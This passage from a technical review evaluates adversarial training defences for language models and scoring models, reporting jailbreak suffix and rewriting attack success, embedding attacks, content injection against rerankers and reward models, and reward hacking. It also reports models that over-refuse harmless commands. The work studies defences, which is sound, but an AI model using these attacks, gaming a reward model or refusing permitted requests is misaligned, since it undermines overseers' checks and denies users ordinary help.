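The suffix attack succeeded much less often on every model, but the rewriting attack still worked on Mistral and on Phi-3 with CAT. The tests used only 40 harmful requests, so even a result of 0% is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. The published figures also contain small errors, such as a rate of 99%, which is impossible with 40 requests, and the 40% that the text gives for R2D2 under the rewriting attack.

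All seven CAT and CAPO models scored lower than the originals on both ordinary benchmarks, losing 0.2 to 3.6 points on MMLU and 0.2 to 1.8 points out of ten on MT-Bench.

Standard MMLU tests can miss refusals because they omit the formatting that marks a message as part of a chat. When Xhonneux and colleagues added this formatting, the original models refused none of 5,700 questions. R2D2 refused 308 and Zephyr with CAT refused 217, while the other CAT and CAPO models refused at most 20.

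The harmless requests in the table are phrased like the commands in the harmful training data. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", so it had partly learned to refuse a style of sentence. Phi-3 with CAT seems to have the same problem more mildly, since it refused a third of the harmless commands but hardly any MMLU questions.

### Whether the adversary mattered

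The perturbations in CAPO's training made models more resistant to attack. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained with them, the suffix attack's success rate fell by 52.5 points on Gemma and 25 points on Phi-3. Without them, it fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 points on Phi-3. The experiment did not include random noise, so it does not show whether the direction of the perturbations mattered. For encoders, random noise often raised ordinary accuracy about as much as adversarial perturbations did.

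Gemma gained 9.4 points on the easier part of ARC and 10.7 on the harder part without perturbations, but lost 2.6 and 4.4 points with them. Phi-3, by contrast, did slightly better on both parts with perturbations than without them.

A single search step cut the suffix attack's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 points, but MMLU and ARC scores fell slightly more than with ten steps.

Xhonneux and colleagues also reported a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under the suffix attack. At that correlation, their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a sample of only four models. An embedding attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation still broke every model they trained.

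The protection against suffixes needs explaining because a suffix lengthens the sequence of embeddings, which puts the altered request outside the training ball, whatever its radius.

### An explanation through in-context learning

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, studied this question in a much simpler model. In-context learning means working out a task from examples in the prompt, without changing any weights. Their prompts contain $N$ solved examples and one query:

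$$(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_N,y_N),\;x_q\qquad\text{with}\qquad y_i=w\cdot x_i$$

The vector $w$ is different for each prompt, so the model has to infer it from the examples to predict $w\cdot x_q$. The model first multiplies each $x_i$ by an embedding matrix $W^E$. It then applies a single layer of linear attention, which combines its inputs by multiplication and omits the softmax of a real transformer.

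During training, an adversary may move the embedding of every example by up to $\epsilon$. At test time, an attacker instead changes the last $M$ inputs themselves, each by up to $\rho$, as a stand-in for a suffix. The worst-case training loss is hard to minimise exactly, so Fu and Wang minimise an upper bound on it and solve for the best model. They then prove that its adversarial risk satisfies

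$$R_{\text{adv}}\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$ are the factors by which $W^E$ stretches its main directions. For a fixed matrix, a larger radius $\epsilon$ in embedding space lowers the bound on errors caused by attacks in input space. (The last step of the proof counts the $M$ altered inputs once where it should count them twice, so the attack term should be $M^2\rho^2/N^2$, but this does not affect the role of $\epsilon$.)

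The bound is also lower when the singular values are similar in size. With $\epsilon = 1$, the ratio of $\sum_i\sigma_i^4$ to $\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4$ is $82/2 = 41$ for singular values of 3 and 1, and $32/17 \approx 1.9$ for values of 2 and 2.

A lower bound does not guarantee a lower risk, as a one-dimensional case shows. Let the inputs and $w$ have variance 1, let $W^E$ be the single number $W$, and suppose there are very many examples. The trained model then predicts

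$$\hat y_q=\frac{W^2}{W^2+\epsilon^2}\;w\,x_q$$

so a larger radius shrinks every answer towards zero. The table sets $W = 1$ and gives half the mean squared error, which is the risk in Fu and Wang's theorem. The weak attack can shift the model's estimate of $w$ by half its true value, and the strong attack by twice its true value.

| Radius $\epsilon$ | Prediction as a share of the correct answer | Risk without an attack | Risk under the weak attack | Risk under the strong attack |
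|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.13 | 0.28 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Always answer zero | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The bound falls as the radius grows, regardless of the attack. The actual risk falls only under the strong attack, and even then a model that ignored its examples would have lower risk. The constant term in the bound is twice the risk of always answering zero, so the theorem cannot show that the trained model has lower risk than that strategy. Always answering zero corresponds to a chatbot refusing everything, and the theory includes no utility loss to prevent it.

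The proof also holds $W^E$ fixed when solving for the best model. If training could lengthen the embeddings, it could cancel the adversary's effect. With $W = 10$ and $\epsilon = 1$, for example, the prediction is 99% of the correct answer. Miyato and colleagues normalised their word embeddings in 2016 to prevent this.

The proof also doesn't cover networks with several layers or softmax attention, text generation, or the difference between harmful and harmless requests. It assumes an attacker who changes examples already in the prompt, whereas a real suffix attack adds new tokens. The theorem is best read as showing that robustness in embedding space and input space can be linked, but it doesn't establish how strong that link is in a real language model.

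### The regulariser on real models

Fu and Wang used the result about singular values to design ER-CAT, which adds a penalty to CAT's objective:

$$\beta\sum_i\big(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma\big)^2$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ is the average singular value and $\beta$ is now the weight of the penalty. The sum is 2 for singular values 3 and 1, and 0 for 2 and 2.

They trained six models and tested them with 100 harmful requests and six attacks. The attack columns in the table below give the mean of the published success rates over the six attacks. As with NEFTune, the win rates against an older OpenAI model come from AlpacaEval, but here they are adjusted for length.

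| Model | Attack success, original | CAT | ER-CAT | Win rate, original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
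| Gemma-2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Both methods made the attacks much less successful, but they also lowered every model's win rate, in some cases severely. Mistral's win rate fell from 91.0% to 15.8% with CAT, even though Fu and Wang had relaxed the original cut-offs to preserve usefulness. NEFTune's random noise had raised win rates on a similar test, but NEFTune applied it to ordinary requests and did not train models to refuse.

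Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT offers a better balance between robustness and usefulness. That is true for Vicuna, where ER-CAT almost doubled the win rate with a small loss of protection, and arguably for Mistral, Llama-2 and Qwen. On Llama-3.1, it was worse than CAT on both measures.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the penalty. CAT weighted the losses on harmful requests by 0.5 and ER-CAT by 0.1, and the lower weight alone could preserve more ordinary ability. Changing $\beta$ from 0.2 to 1 had no consistent effect on Vicuna or Qwen, and that comparison did not include $\beta = 0$. A fair test would run CAT with ER-CAT's weight of 0.1.

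Other researchers have changed where the perturbations act. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (May 2026) describes MixAT, which combines embedding perturbations with attacks on real tokens and takes about as long to train as CAT. Latent adversarial training perturbs the vectors inside the network. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (July 2026) combined it with ReFT, which trains small changes to those vectors and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. The paper found that these changes should be applied to a window of tokens at the end of the input, and not in very late layers. It tested language models as classifiers and left free-text generation for later work.

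### Retrievers, rerankers and reward models

Some language models only give a text a score. A retriever finds passages relevant to a query in a large collection, and a reranker puts the best candidates in order. A reward model rates a chatbot's answers, often to train another model. These scoring models' mistakes are easier to define than a chatbot's, because an irrelevant passage should not outscore a relevant one.

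Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, treated all three as classifiers. For each query, a retriever or reranker has to pick the relevant passage out of eight, and a reward model has to pick the better of two answers. They compared several additions to this training:

- **PGD** takes one adversarial step from a random start in embedding space, and adds the loss on the perturbed text to the ordinary loss.
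- **Simple edits** add, delete or swap characters and words.
- **HotFlip** uses gradients to choose replacement tokens.
- **Content injection** inserts an unrelated sentence. For retrievers and rerankers, it may also insert the query into an irrelevant passage.
- **Paraphrasing** trains the model to give a text and its paraphrase similar scores.

For simple edits, HotFlip and inserted sentences, the extra loss is $\max(0,\,s(x')-s(x))^2$, where $s(x)$ and $s(x')$ are the passage's scores before and after the edit. An edit that raises the score from 1.2 to 1.5 adds a loss of 0.09, and one that lowers the score adds none. A combined method used everything except paraphrasing, which had given little protection.

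The table shows each model at medium training strength. The task score averages the usual tests for that kind of model. The two middle columns give the average number of edits an attack needed, counting a failed attack as 512, so higher is better. The last column gives the share of inserted sentences that raised a good text's score.

| Model and training | Task score | Simple edits needed | Language-model swaps needed | Inserted sentence success |
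|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, ordinary | 57.0 | 63 | 34 | 31.2% |
| Retriever, PGD | 58.1 | 80 | 36 | 28.2% |
| Retriever, content injection | 57.0 | 64 | 34 | 10.2% |
| Retriever, combined | 57.7 | 163 | 44 | 10.4% |
| Reranker, ordinary | 61.5 | 122 | 88 | 21.1% |
| Reranker, PGD | 62.2 | 168 | 91 | 20.1% |
| Reranker, content injection | 61.9 | 112 | 83 | 0.2% |
| Reranker, combined | 62.4 | 273 | 116 | 0.3% |
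| Reward model, ordinary | 63.3 | 98 | 49 | 2.33% |
| Reward model, PGD | 63.3 | 148 | 66 | 1.99% |
| Reward model, content injection | 63.4 | 163 | 74 | 0.03% |
| Reward model, combined | 62.9 | 276 | 83 | 0.03% |

With PGD, ordinary performance rose by 1.1 points for the retriever and 0.7 for the reranker, and held steady for the reward model. The combined method also raised the retriever's and reranker's scores, but lowered the reward model's by 0.4. These results resemble those for encoders such as BERT. The training is also similar, since PGD perturbs the same texts used to train the model on its task.

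The comparison slightly favours the adversarial methods because Tamber and colleagues chose the medium strength to minimise the loss on held-out data, and ordinary training has no equivalent setting to tune. They also did not test random noise.

Protection against one kind of attack carried over poorly to others. Stronger PGD training increased the number of edits needed to make each of the three models fail, but its effect on resistance to inserted text was inconsistent. For example, it made rerankers more vulnerable to inserted queries. Training on inserted content did not protect the reranker against edits, but it protected the reward model against them even more than PGD training did.

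Training on inserted content almost stopped inserted sentences from fooling the reranker and the reward model, but no method came close to stopping attacks that edit a text's words. These attacks could make up to 512 edits and score 256 candidates at each step. Swaps proposed by a language model still fooled the combined reward model 97% of the time. Tamber and colleagues found that the same defences looked much stronger against attacks with a smaller budget.

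In some of those successful attacks, however, the scorer may not have made a mistake. The test assumes that an irrelevant passage or a rejected answer is still bad after hundreds of replacements. But a language model proposes words that fit the context, so the altered text may deserve a different score, as with attacks on film reviews.

### Training a chatbot with a hardened reward model

Training a chatbot with a reward model can encourage reward hacking, in which the chatbot produces answers that score well without being good. This is in effect an attack on the reward model that lasts throughout training. Tamber and colleagues therefore trained Llama-3.1-8B with an ordinary reward model and with combined ones of medium and high strength, then used Gemini 3 Flash to compare the resulting chatbots on 1,774 prompts.

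The judge preferred the chatbots trained with the hardened reward models in about 46% of cases and those trained with the ordinary one in 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. The difference was statistically significant in all four comparisons. The preferred chatbots had also drifted less from the original Llama, which is consistent with less reward hacking.

The high-strength reward model had a higher loss on unaltered held-out data than the ordinary one, but training with it produced better chatbots. A reward model's ordinary accuracy therefore does not fully predict how useful it will be in training. Tamber and colleagues used only combined reward models in this experiment, so the contribution of the embedding perturbations is unknown.
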